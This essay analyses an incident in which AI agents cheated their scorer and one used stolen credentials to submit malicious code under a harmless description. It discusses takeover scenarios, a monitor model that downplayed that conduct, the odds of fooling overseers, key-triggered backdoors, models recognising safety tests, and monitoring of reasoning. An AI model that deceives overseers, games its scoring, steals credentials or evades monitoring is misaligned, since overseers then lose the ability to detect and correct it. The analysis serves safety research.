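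In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) speaks for herself, not her fellow investigators. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines a group of agents that first keeps running unnoticed inside an AI company, then gains influence over its security and newer models as the company hands them more of its work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

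Cotra's percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. One reader objected that most ways of seizing power would not exist in six months, but another took the forecast to cover only the first step. Her scenario also requires agents to hide from people for a long time. The agents in July made little attempt to hide, although Cotra thinks they easily could have if they had been worried about human investigators.

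To deceive an overseer on purpose, a model has to know what the overseer checks and what mistakes it makes. The July agents had a published paper, internet access and about 1,200 collaborators, but they still misunderstood how OpenAI scored them. The adversary that beat KataGo learned from the result of every game, while these agents got no results until they submitted their work. Their wasted effort is good evidence that a determined search can fail for lack of feedback.

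Future models may be better informed, because developers publish their methods and later models train on those publications. The overseer may also be closely related to the model it checks and share many of its weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating.

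GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have exaggerated the concern, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators saw no sign that either copy was lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. The flaw made bad conduct look better than it was, even though nobody had searched for it.

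The number of attempts matters as much as knowledge. Suppose that each attempt to fool an overseer succeeds with probability q, and that the developers notice a failed attempt with probability c and then shut the model down. The chance that the model succeeds before they catch it is q/(q + (1 − q)c). With q at one in 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on c:

| Share of failed attempts that the developers notice | Chance that the model succeeds first |
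|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

A human attacker who loses an account can open another, but a misaligned model may lose everything at its first failure if somebody notices the failure and understands it. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the model learns nothing from its failures. A frozen model normally remembers nothing from one test to the next, which helps the developers, but the message board let the July agents pass on what they had learned. Developers can also give the search extra attempts by retraining a model they have caught until it passes the same overseer.

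OpenAI's experience suggests that an organisation can see a warning and still fail to act on it. Its staff observed the agent in late May, but this did not lead to a shutdown, so the practical effect was the same as if they had not noticed it. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

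More testing can't provide certainty that a model will behave well. A comment under *AGI Ruin*, an essay in which Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect disaster, points out that some conditions are easier to check than to satisfy, such as having the right decryption key. A model that behaved badly only when it saw such a key would pass every test its developers could devise, because they could no more find the key than someone attacking the cipher could.

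The same comment argues that no method of inspecting a model's internals can identify bad behaviour in every possible model. Both points show that a guarantee is impossible in general, but not that real training tends to produce models whose bad behaviour can't be detected. Developers could still gather strong evidence about a particular model.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model can recognise the test. Suppose one candidate model in 100 is dangerously misaligned, and the overseer approves 95% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. An approved model then has about a one in 1,900 chance of being misaligned. If the misaligned candidates can recognise the test and pass every time, the chance is about one in 95, slightly higher than the one in 100 before the test, and the developers will trust the model more because it passed.

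The July agents gave themselves away in their written reasoning. They expected a scorer to check their actions but seemed to assume it would not read their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on this reasoning, which is probably one reason its monitors could have caught the agents. OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed that a developer can lose this source of evidence by using it to train the model.
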